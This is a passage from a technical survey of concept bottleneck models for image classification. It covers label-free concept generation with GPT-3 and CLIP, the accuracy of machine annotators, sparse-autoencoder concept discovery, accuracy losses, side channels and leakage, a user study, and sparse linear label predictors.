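This can save many labels. If 100 images per concept were enough, 112 concepts would take 11,200 labels, and the same bank could serve later tasks. But the frozen network may not encode a concept in a single direction, or at all. A direction learned from one kind of picture may also work poorly on another kind.

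With CLIP, even the bank is unnecessary. CLIP is a vision-language model whose image and text encoders learned from captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. The text encoder can therefore turn the words "red wing" into a direction. This works only if the network being converted is CLIP's own image encoder, because other networks don't share the text encoder's space.

### The label-free pipeline, step by step

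*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction and also automated the choice of concepts. The method still needs class labels, but not concept labels. It became a standard comparison for later work.

The pipeline begins with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. For each class, the researchers ask the model for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the important features include a bright orange colour, a small, round body and a long, flowing tail. The prompts contain the same two example answers for every dataset. The researchers run each prompt twice and combine the results.

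Five filters then clean up the list. The table shows them applied to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck, for which GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts.

| What the filter removes | Cutoff | Examples from CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions | Over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Near-copies of a class name | Text similarity above 0.85 | "a cat", "truck driver" | 164 |
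| Near-copies of another concept | Text similarity above 0.9 | "the ocean" (too close to "the sea") | 154 |
| Concepts missing from the images | Average of the five highest CLIP scores below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Concepts the model learns poorly | Similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | "a house", "a wheel" | 142 |

The last filter runs only after the concept predictor has been fitted. The concepts "legs" and "a wheel" were removed even though the dataset is full of horses and trucks. CLIP responds weakly to such low-resolution pictures, so these two filters partly measure what the models can detect rather than what the images contain.

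The filters barely affect accuracy, which was 86.3% with all of them and 86.6% with none, but they matter for the explanations. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

Next, the pipeline runs every training image through CLIP and the backbone, which is the network the developer wants to convert. The backbone produces activations h(x). CLIP scores image i against concept j as Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ), where E_I and E_T are its image and text encoders and tⱼ is the text of the concept.

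The concept predictor is one linear layer on the backbone, g(x) = W h(x). For each concept, training compares two lists with one entry per image: the layer's outputs, q, and CLIP's scores, P. It rescales both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and maximises

sim = (q³ · P³) / (‖q³‖ ‖P³‖)

where the cube applies to each entry separately. This is the cosine of the angle between the cubed lists. Cubing gives most of the weight to images that match the concept strongly, because an entry of 3 becomes 27 while an entry of 1 stays at 1. The backbone stays frozen, and it doesn't have to resemble CLIP.

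Finally, the pipeline freezes W and fits a linear label predictor with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the penalty to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read.

The whole process took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor, and scaled to ImageNet with about 4,500 concepts. On CUB it used 211 concepts from GPT-3 and none of the dataset's concept names or labels. Species accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 76.7% for the unconstrained model. However, the backbone had already learned to classify these same birds, so its features suited the task well.

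Oikarinen and colleagues also paid people to rate, on a five-point scale, how well the names of ImageNet concepts fitted the ten images that scored highest for each. The average was 3.91 for the bottleneck's concepts and 3.65 for units of the original network, which an automatic method had named. The researchers rated a smaller sample themselves and gave lower ratings, but found a similar gap (3.66 and 3.30). The test covers only the ten highest-scoring images, so it would not detect a concept whose scores are wrong on thousands of others.

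### What a language model puts on the list

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried taking the concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. On four of their five datasets, accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher with GPT-3's concepts than with ConceptNet's. On the bird dataset, the model was only 2.2% accurate with ConceptNet's concepts, because ConceptNet has nothing useful on names such as "Groove billed Ani".

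But GPT-3's list of concepts changes from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated the ImageNet concepts, accuracy barely changed, though the explanations for the same images used partly different concepts with different weights. A user who treats an explanation as the reason for a prediction might therefore have been given a different reason after another run.

Some strange concepts also get through the filters. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and several descriptions of birdsong, which no photograph can show, in the published bird vocabularies. High accuracy doesn't rule out such entries, because a long list of meaningless concepts can still predict the label well, as Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts did.

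A sensible concept can also give the model a shortcut. To find such concepts, Kim and colleagues use a vision-language model to describe every training image, extract keywords from the descriptions, and measure how strongly each keyword correlates with the class. If "tree" correlates strongly with "landbird", they delete concepts similar to "tree" from the list. This helps against background cues, but real features of a class also correlate with it, so someone should check what the filter removes. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes an entropy-based measure of how well a set of concepts suits a dataset.

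### Other machine annotators

Later methods keep the list of concepts but change how a machine detects them. LaBo ("Language in a Bottle") trains no concept predictor. It passes CLIP's similarity scores straight to a linear label predictor, so CLIP has to run on every new image. Its original bird model used at least 2,000 concepts.

VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's scores with those of Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a text description and draws a box around whatever matches it. The method discards weak matches, uses the rest as yes-or-no labels, and trains a concept predictor on them with the ordinary concept loss. Because the boxes show where each concept is, which a single similarity score for the whole image doesn't, the method can also add cut-outs of the boxed regions to the training set, so that the predictor learns to recognise a wing without its background.

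A developer can also get labels by asking a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. Kim and colleagues showed each training image to LLaVA, an open model of this kind, and asked whether the object had each attribute. They compared the answers with CUB's labels on a version of the dataset with substituted backgrounds. LLaVA found 92% of the attributes that were present (its recall), but only 21% of its "yes" answers were right (its precision). The researchers noticed that it often attributed features of the background to the object. For example, it tended to call an object wooden if it lay on a wooden table.

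### Discovering concepts before naming them

All of these methods fix the concepts before looking at the data. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, object that such concepts may not predict the label well or may not be learnable from the available images. The alternative is to find the patterns that a network already uses and name them.

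The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from thousands of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. This constraint often makes a unit respond to one recurring pattern, such as fur or wheels. Discover-then-Name (Rao and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations, uses CLIP to match each unit to a word, and fits a linear label predictor on the units. De Santis and colleagues instead take the units from the network they want to explain, then have a multimodal language model name them and label a selected subset of images. DCBM (2025) compares images with typical image segments, so it starts from visual examples instead of words.

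The drawback is that the developer can't specify the concepts in advance. A radiologist who wants a score for joint space narrowing may not find a unit for it. The autoencoder's vocabulary is also far larger than most tasks need.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, address the size of the vocabulary. They start with a frozen backbone, a pool of unnamed units from a sparse autoencoder, and a teacher, which is an unconstrained classifier trained on the same backbone. The method then adds one concept at a time:

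1. It fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can with a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far. The part it can't fit is the residual, R.
2. It takes the images with the largest residuals and finds the regions that influence the teacher's prediction but not the bottleneck's.
3. It shortlists the units that are active in those regions.
4. It scores each shortlisted unit by ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the unit's activations over all images. The score is high when the unit is active on the images that the current concepts explain badly. The best unit joins the bottleneck.

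On a ten-class image task, the eleventh round added a unit for toothed chains, which helped the model recognize chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped it recognize golf balls. The process stops when the bottleneck's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or stops improving.

The method then retrains the label predictor with nested dropout. At each training step, it picks a random number l and hides every concept chosen after the l-th. This teaches the predictor to work with any number of concepts, so it can use fewer for easy images. The predictor needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on a picture of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on a harder picture of a polar bear.

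Stammer and colleagues tested this on six image datasets. The bottleneck matched its teacher's accuracy on most of them, and on five it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on all the active units. With randomly chosen concepts, the bottleneck needed 231 on average and was 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher. With the full method, it needed 145 and was 0.4 points less accurate. In a news classification task, the bottleneck reached 90.4% accuracy with 94 concepts, the same as a linear classifier on 31,477. The hardest case was skin lesions, where the teacher was weak and the bottleneck still needed half of the active units.

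Naming comes last, when there are few enough concepts to name carefully. An automated agent creates or edits images to test, for example, whether a unit responds to a colour or a shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, which is realistic for a hundred concepts but not for thirty thousand. The check matters because the method copies the teacher, including its mistakes. If the teacher recognises waterbirds by the water, the bottleneck will probably acquire a concept for water.

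### Are machine labels good enough?

The direct way to test machine annotators is to run them on data that already has human labels. Debole and colleagues did this in 2025 on three datasets. Shapes3d has computer-generated objects with 42 concepts such as "red floor", CelebA has celebrity faces with 39 concepts such as "wearing hat", and CUB has 112 bird attributes. The researchers gave every method the human list of concepts so that they could test detection separately from the choice of vocabulary. The table shows precision and then recall for each annotator, averaged over concepts.

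| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No annotator is reliable on all three datasets. The poor results on Shapes3d are surprising because its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial pictures differ too much from the photographs the annotators were trained on.

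LLaVA's precision of 0.92 on the birds is much higher than the 0.21 that Kim and colleagues measured, but the LLaVA versions, images and prompts all differed. Debole and colleagues' prompt began by naming the class, so LLaVA could answer from what it knew about the species without looking closely at the photograph. Such answers can score well on CUB because its concept labels are the same for every image in a class. On a task with instance-level concepts, such as the knees, this prompt would leak the class label into the concept annotations.

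The annotation errors carry over into the trained models. The 2025 paper's concept scores for those models are hard to interpret because many fall below 0.5, which on the usual scale is worse than guessing. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, repeats the comparison with a clearer measure, F1, and adds a dataset of skin lesions. The results below list the concept score first, then the task score. A model that marked every concept absent would get a concept score of about 0.45.

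| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for all images | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| LaBo | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.27 |
| Label-free | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.67 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.60 |

Except for VLG-CBM on the birds, the machine-labelled models detect concepts at best slightly better than a model that always predicts "absent". Several still predict the label very well. The label-free model scores 0.96 on the Shapes3d task but has a concept score of 0.57, so its accuracy must come from something other than correctly named concepts.

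Kim and colleagues found one such source in a post-hoc model that used CLIP to score only the 112 bird attributes. A classifier trained on those scores predicted whether the background was land or water with 72.8% accuracy. When the scores came from a concept predictor trained on human labels, accuracy was 53.0%, close to chance. The CLIP scores for wings and bills evidently contained information about the background.

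Models trained on machine labels do not always leak more than those trained on human labels, though. Debole and colleagues' 2025 leakage measure runs from 0 to 1 and compares how well predicted and true concepts predict the task label. On CelebA, leakage was 0.41 for the model with human labels and 0.92 for VLG-CBM, which uses machine labels. On the bird images, it was 0.10 with human labels and at most 0.02 with machine labels.

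The test was arguably harsh on machine labels. Debole and colleagues turned off concept filtering so that every model kept the full list of concepts, whereas the label-free pipeline normally drops concepts it can't detect. Oikarinen and colleagues had also advised against using their method on specialised data such as medical images when human labels exist.

A bigger limitation is the age and size of the models used as annotators. CLIP dates from 2021. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to annotate better, but chose a small version of LLaVA because it cost much less to run. The 2026 comparison also relies on CLIP and Grounding DINO for its machine labels, so neither study shows how well the strongest vision-language models of 2026 would do. Those models are probably much better at recognising a buff belly. However, asking about every concept for every image in the bird training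 set would still take more than 500,000 questions, and the developer would need some human labels to find out how often the answers were wrong.

### Adding a few hundred expert labels

Once a developer has paid for those human labels, the model can learn from them too. *Concepts Worth Having* proposes a way to do so that ignores the vision-language model's answers and keeps only its sense of which images are alike. A frozen encoder, either CLIP or the purely visual model DINOv3, turns each image into a vector. For each concept, the method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unlabelled point from nearby labelled ones and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The influence of one image on another shrinks with the distance between their vectors:

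K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

Here α sets the overall scale and ρ sets how quickly the influence fades. The label predictor then trains on the predicted concepts of all the images, as in sequential training.

The developer can also use the uncertainty estimates to decide what to label next. The experiments started with 40 fully labelled images. Each of five rounds then added labels equivalent to 60 more, for the concepts the model was least certain about. This worked better than choosing at random.

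With 340 labelled images and DINOv3, the concept scores were 0.89 on Shapes3d, 0.65 on CelebA, 0.66 on the skin lesions and 0.89 on the birds. An ordinary bottleneck model trained on 340 labelled images scored 0.77, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.70. All four scores with DINOv3 are well above those of the machine-labelled models, and the skin-lesion and bird scores are slightly above those of the model with human labels for every image.

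Much of the gain comes from the pretrained encoder. A plain linear classifier did about as well as the Gaussian process on the same DINOv3 vectors for CelebA and the skin lesions, so a developer could reasonably try that first. Labelling 340 bird photographs for 112 attributes takes at most 38,080 answers, which would cost about $1,500 at four cents each.

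## How much accuracy does the bottleneck cost?

A concept bottleneck model is usually less accurate than an unconstrained model of the same kind, but the loss varies widely. Koh and colleagues' joint models lost about two points on the bird dataset and nothing on the knee x-rays. Recent models with machine-generated concept lists have lost 9 points on ImageNet100 (photographs in 100 classes) and almost 14 on Places365 (365 kinds of scene). Designers can recover much of the lost accuracy, but doing so usually makes the model less interpretable.

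### Where the accuracy goes

The loss can come from the concept set, the concept predictor g or the label predictor f.

An incomplete concept set puts a ceiling on accuracy. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, worked out this ceiling for a simplified case. The concepts follow normal distributions, and the label is positive when a weighted sum of them, plus some noise, is above zero. A model that knows only some of the concepts can then reach an accuracy of at most

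1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S / (U + σ²))

S is the variance in the sum that the known concepts account for, U is the variance from the missing concepts that the known ones can't predict, and σ² is the noise variance. With S = 9, U = 8 and σ² = 1, the accuracy ceiling is 75%. If the model had every concept, S would be 17 and U would be 0, and the ceiling would rise to about 92%.

Accuracy also depends on how the missing concepts relate to the known ones. If a missing concept favours a positive label but is usually absent when the known concepts favour one, the two partly cancel, so the known concepts predict the label less well. In simulations by Parisini and colleagues, this kind of conflict significantly lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models. An unconstrained network did about equally well whether the missing concepts opposed the known ones or reinforced them.

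Errors in the concept predictor g add to the loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model got only 3.1% of its concepts wrong, but with 112 concepts that is about 3.5 errors per photograph.

Finally, f can be too simple. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a label that is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label completely, but a linear f gets at most three of the four combinations right.

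A developer with true concept labels can tell these causes apart. If f predicts much better from the true concepts than from the predicted concepts, g's errors are a cause. If a flexible network predicts much better than the linear f from the true concepts, f is too simple. Any gap that remains comes from missing concepts.

### The choice of baseline

Koh and colleagues compared their models with an end-to-end network trained on the same task. Models built on a frozen encoder are usually compared with a linear probe, here a linear classifier that predicts the label directly from the encoder's activations. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses both baselines.

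The table gives their results as accuracy for the first three datasets, mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, and AUROC for the skin lesions. Mean average precision rewards ranking the right images first, and AUROC is the chance that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one. The last column shows results for models with an added side channel, a direct path from the input to the label.

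| Dataset | Baseline | Baseline score | Bottleneck | With side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probe | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear probe | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB birds | Trained network | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| COCO-Stuff | Linear probe | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | Trained network | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC skin lesions | Linear probe | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

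The bottleneck's 2.4-point loss on the birds is measured against a network that was only 61.2% accurate, whereas Koh and colleagues' unconstrained network reached 82.5% on the same 200 species. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the bottleneck comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100, which is generous given the losses of 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ISIC.

Their CIFAR-100 model reached 52% accuracy with 170 concepts and 60% with 527 concepts from ConceptNet, detected through CLIP's text encoder. The concept list therefore probably explains part of the gap.

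### Learning from a teacher

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, introduces CBM-Suite, a set of changes meant to make these models more accurate and more dependent on their concepts. One change is distillation, in which a model learns to copy the outputs of a stronger one, its teacher. The teacher is the linear probe on the same encoder. The label predictor trains on both the true labels and the teacher's scores for every class. These scores give more information than the label alone, such as that a picture of a gull looks somewhat like a tern.

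The researchers used a ResNet-50 encoder and concept lists from GPT-3:

| Dataset | Plain bottleneck | With distillation | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

Distillation closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth of it on Places365. It adds no unnamed units, and in CBM-Suite it trains only f, so it can't put new information into the concept scores. But it can train f to make better use of information that has already leaked into them. The paper says distilled models need more testing for leakage.

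The gap also depends on which vision-language model supplies the concept scores. With a ResNet on ImageNet100, the bottleneck was 1.2 points less accurate than the probe when SigLIP supplied the scores and 5.7 points less accurate when SAIL did. With SigLIP scores and the Perception Encoder, a stronger image encoder, the gap fell to 0.4 points (96.14% for the bottleneck and 96.56% for the probe).

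This makes comparisons between published methods hard to read. The paper sets its best results beside those that LaBo and the label-free pipeline reported:

| Dataset | LaBo | Label-free | CBM-Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 81.00% | 74.31% | 86.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.82% | 65.13% | 92.50% |
| Places365 | – | 43.68% | 54.64% |
| ImageNet | 83.97% | 71.95% | 81.56% |

CBM-Suite used the Perception Encoder on every dataset except CUB, and the other methods used different encoders. Its 54.64% accuracy on Places365 is higher than the ResNet-50 probe's 47.33%. The table therefore can't show how much of CBM-Suite's lead comes from its method rather than its encoder.

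### Adding a side channel

The last column of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' table shows accuracy with a side channel, a correction they fit after the bottleneck is complete. They freeze the concept scores ĉ and the label predictor f, then train a linear function r on the encoder's activations h, so the class scores become f(ĉ) + r(h). On CIFAR-100, this recovered 16 of the 18 accuracy points lost to the bottleneck.

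A user can still correct a concept, but the correction changes only f(ĉ), and by the same amount as before. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested such hybrids on datasets where the simple post-hoc model had responded poorly to corrections. The hybrids were slightly more accurate on average, but they did not respond significantly better to corrections.

Another option is to add unnamed units alongside the named concepts. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, added them to the 112 bird concepts. With 16 extra units, the species error fell from 0.199 to 0.183. With 144 it fell to 0.177, close to the 0.175 of Koh and colleagues' unconstrained network. Concept error also fell slightly, from 0.031 to 0.028. But their model also uses a small neural network to compute new concept weights for each image, so some of the gain may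 come from those weights. A user can read the weights but may not know why they differ between two birds.

Debot and Marra propose a way to measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They run the model normally, then again with the side channel replaced by its average over the training data, so that only the concepts vary with the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. On 1,000 test images, the true score should lie within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. (The paper's own example gives 2 points, which is too narrow for the inequality it uses.)

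Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were sufficient. They then penalized disagreement between the two modes. On the addition task, models with a neural network as f learned to work without the side channel and stayed accurate. Models with a linear f could not both stay accurate and rely on the concepts, because they were using the side channel to make up for f's simplicity.

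When the task was to predict whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and much of the weight moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. A developer who adds a side channel should probably try this penalty before assuming that the channel is necessary.

### Two vectors per concept

Concept embedding models give each concept more room instead of adding a separate channel. For each concept i, the model computes two vectors from the image, vᵢ⁺ for when the concept is present and vᵢ⁻ for when it is absent. A scoring layer reads both and outputs the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors:

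vᵢ = p̂ᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) vᵢ⁻

Suppose vᵢ⁺ is (2, 0), vᵢ⁻ is (0, 1) and p̂ᵢ is 0.1. The mixture is then (0.2, 0.9). If a user says that the concept is present, p̂ᵢ becomes 1 and the mixture becomes (2, 0). The label predictor receives the mixtures for all the concepts, so with vectors of length 16, it receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird concepts instead of 112.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the design on a celebrity-face task with 256 classes but six concepts. Six yes-or-no answers have only 64 combinations, so hard concepts could not separate all the classes. The embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than an end-to-end network of the same capacity. It also responded well to corrections, whereas a bottleneck with the same number of units, most of them unnamed, hardly responded.

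The drawback of the extra room is that both vectors come from the image and can contain more than the concept. When the researchers simulated users who entered wrong values, the embedding model tolerated a few mistakes better than models with single scores. They suggest this is because the wrong vector still carries information about the label. But this also means that "red wing: absent" can pass on much more than the absence of a red wing. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, based on one training run of each.

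### When the bottleneck does nothing

High accuracy is only worth having here if it comes from the concepts. In many recent models it may not, and the reason is simple algebra. The post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM models all compute their concept scores with one linear layer, W_c, and their class scores with another, W_f. Leaving out constant terms:

ĉ = W_c h

class scores = W_f ĉ = W_f W_c h = W h, where W = W_f W_c

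A linear probe also has the form W h. Suppose there are two activations, and the concept layer scores "red wing" as h₁ + h₂ and "long bill" as h₁ − h₂. If the best probe for a species is 3h₁ + h₂, then f can reproduce it as 2 × "red wing" + "long bill". With another pair of concepts, scored as 5h₁ and h₁ + h₂, f can get the same result using the weights 0.4 and 1, so the names of the concepts make no difference to the prediction.

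A concept layer can copy any linear classifier on the encoder's activations perfectly if it has at least as many independent concept scores as there are activations. For a layer of k random directions and an encoder with d activations, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that the expected squared error in copying any linear classifier is at most proportional to 1 − k/d, and is zero once k reaches d. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 activations, 512 random concepts would lower that limit by a quarter compared with having no concepts.

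The number of concepts needed may be much smaller in practice. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that a network's activations tend to occupy only a few of the available dimensions. If they fill a linear subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. On CIFAR-100, common post-hoc models with real concept lists did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

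CBM-Suite replaced the names of the ImageNet100 concepts with random strings of letters and, in a separate test, with terms from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Linear bottleneck models were more than 85% accurate with either list.

Their remedy is to put a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, between two layers of the concept predictor, so that the matrices no longer multiply into one. With this change, random strings gave about 25 percentage points less accuracy on ImageNet100 than relevant concepts did. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the model with random strings was still right about 60% of the time on a task where guessing gives 1%.

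*Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses a tree of decisions in which each node has its own concepts. With random concepts, the tree still reached 75% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but a flat bottleneck with the same number of them did better.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested whether a model with sensible concept names uses them correctly. They used artificial images of single objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, so they knew every concept and the exact rule that maps the concepts to the 36 classes. They trained bottleneck models in several ways and measured each model's accuracy with its learned label predictor and again with the correct rule in its place.

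| Source of concept labels | Learned label predictor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's images | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on visually different images | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

A user could not tell from the middle column that the concept scores were wrong, because the learned predictor had adapted to whatever they contained. The errors showed only with the correct rule. Grounding DINO, which supplies VLG-CBM's labels, reached 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

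Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out in training, but systematic errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, do not. The researchers measure systematic error by correlating the annotator's errors with the encoder's activations. They attribute Grounding DINO's poor result to the unusual images, which were plain shapes on a white background, so it may well do better on photographs. The method still gives a useful check for any task with some true concept labels and a known rule.

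### Accuracy with five concepts

Srivastava and colleagues respond to the problem of random concepts by limiting how many concepts a model may use. They measure the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class, and compare models at the same value, such as five. With so few concepts, a model can't reproduce a good probe from random directions, though well-chosen concepts might still be enough to identify a class. Five concepts are also easier for a person to read than the 25 to 35 that the label-free pipeline uses.

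With five effective concepts, VLG-CBM was 4.27 to 51.09 points more accurate than earlier methods across five benchmarks. The margin was 0.45 to 29.78 points when averaged over several limits on the number of effective concepts. Much of the earlier methods' accuracy apparently depended on using many concepts at once.

A low number doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts. De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with unrelated text and found images that the model still classified correctly from one or two concepts. This happens because, when labeling a training image, VLG-CBM queries the object detector only about the concepts listed for that image's class. A concept listed for gulls can therefore be marked present only in pictures of gulls, so the model can learn to detect gulls under any name on that list. A developer can avoid this by querying every concept on every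 image, which takes many more queries.

### Do people decide better?

The usual reason for accepting a less accurate model is that people can work with it better. Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested this with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, a familiar task with vague concepts such as "time pressure". The other group told apart two species of sparrow, an unfamiliar task with visible concepts such as "striped chest". Each participant judged ten items with one of four kinds of support. The model had six concepts and was right about eight of the ten items.

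| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, every kind of support helped, but concepts gave no significant overall advantage over the label alone. Concepts helped when the model was wrong. Participants who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of those emails, while those who saw only the label were right on 55%. On the sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without support, but neither did significantly better than the group with the label alone.

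Participants used the corrections sensibly, changing 33% of the wrong concepts on the sparrows and 5% of the right ones. But about a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without these people, the group's accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence, because people who choose to interact may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference on the emails.

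Those who did interact rated the model lower on one of the eight trust questions, the one about whether it could do better than a novice. Lower trust may be appropriate for a model that is wrong on a fifth of the items.

The study doesn't show whether the concepts make up for the lost accuracy, because the group that saw only a label got it from the same bottleneck model. In practice, the alternative would be an unconstrained model, which might be more accurate. Concepts added 2 to 4 points over the label alone. Even if those differences are real, a bottleneck that lowers the model's accuracy by 9 or 14 points would probably leave people worse off. Where the loss is close to zero, as on the knee x-rays, the concepts could be worth having.

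## How should the label be computed from the concepts?

The label predictor f should be accurate and readable, and it should respond sensibly when a user corrects a concept. It is readable if a user can check whether each concept moves the prediction in a plausible direction. *Measuring What Matters* gives the example of a clinician checking that streaks in a mole raise the predicted probability of melanoma. An expert may also want to build that knowledge into f as a constraint.

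Verghese and colleagues turn the requirement about corrections into an inequality. Let R_S be the average label loss after a user has corrected the concepts in the set S. Then f should satisfy

R_{S ∪ {i}} ≤ R_S

for every set S and every further concept i, so that no correction makes things worse on average. With k concepts there are k · 2^(k−1) such steps, which is 5,120 for ten concepts and far too many to check for fifty. A step can fail because correcting one concept and leaving related ones alone creates a combination that f never met in training, such as a wing that is both wholly red and wholly brown.

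More accurate ways of computing the label are often harder to read, and most developers settle for a linear layer. Knab and colleagues' table lists more than 100 works, of which about 70 use a linear layer, six use symbolic rules and three use a language model.

### Reading a linear layer

A linear f gives each class y the score

s_y = b_y + Σⱼ w_yj ĉⱼ

where w_yj is the weight of concept j for class y and b_y is a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the weights for "cardinal" are 2 for a red wing, 1.5 for a crest and −1 for a long bill, and the concept scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The contributions are 1.8, 1.2 and −0.1. If a user corrects the red wing to 0, the cardinal score drops by 1.8, whatever the other concepts are.

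These weights are easy to misread because only differences between classes affect the probabilities. If the red wing has a weight of 3 for "tanager" and a smaller positive weight for "cardinal", finding one makes tanager more likely relative to cardinal. The scale of the input matters too. With logits, an absent concept might score −3, so a weight of −1 would contribute +3.

When concept scores are probabilities, an absent concept contributes nothing to the label. Knab and colleagues point out that a score of 0 can mean weak evidence, clear absence or no information. An explanation for "living room" therefore can't list "not outdoors" as a reason, even if the absence of the "outdoors" concept ruled out the alternatives.

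### Keeping only a few weights

A linear f for the 200 bird species and 112 concepts has 22,400 weights, and one for ImageNet's thousand classes with 4,500 concepts has 4.5 million. Nobody will read those, so developers add a penalty that sets most of them to zero. The usual choice is the elastic net:

min over W, b of (1/n) Σᵢ L_Y(W ĉᵢ + b, yᵢ) + λ [ α Σ |w| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ w² ]

The last two sums run over all the weights in W. λ sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the λ of joint training), and α divides the penalty between absolute values and squares.

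The absolute-value part produces the zeros. Suppose a single weight would equal a without a penalty, and the loss grows as ½(w − a)². Adding λ|w| moves the weight towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 2 becomes 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 becomes exactly 0. A squared penalty, (λ/2)w², divides both by 1.5, giving about 1.33 and 0.2, so neither becomes zero. The elastic net keeps some of the squared penalty because it spreads weight over correlated concepts. With the absolute-value penalty alone, f may keep "red wing" and drop "red back" almost arbitrarily, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the back doesn't matter.

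With 25 or 30 weights per class, a user can read the whole list, notice an absurd entry and see in advance which corrections could affect a class. A dense linear f can also reproduce an ordinary classifier from meaningless concepts, and using fewer weights makes this harder.

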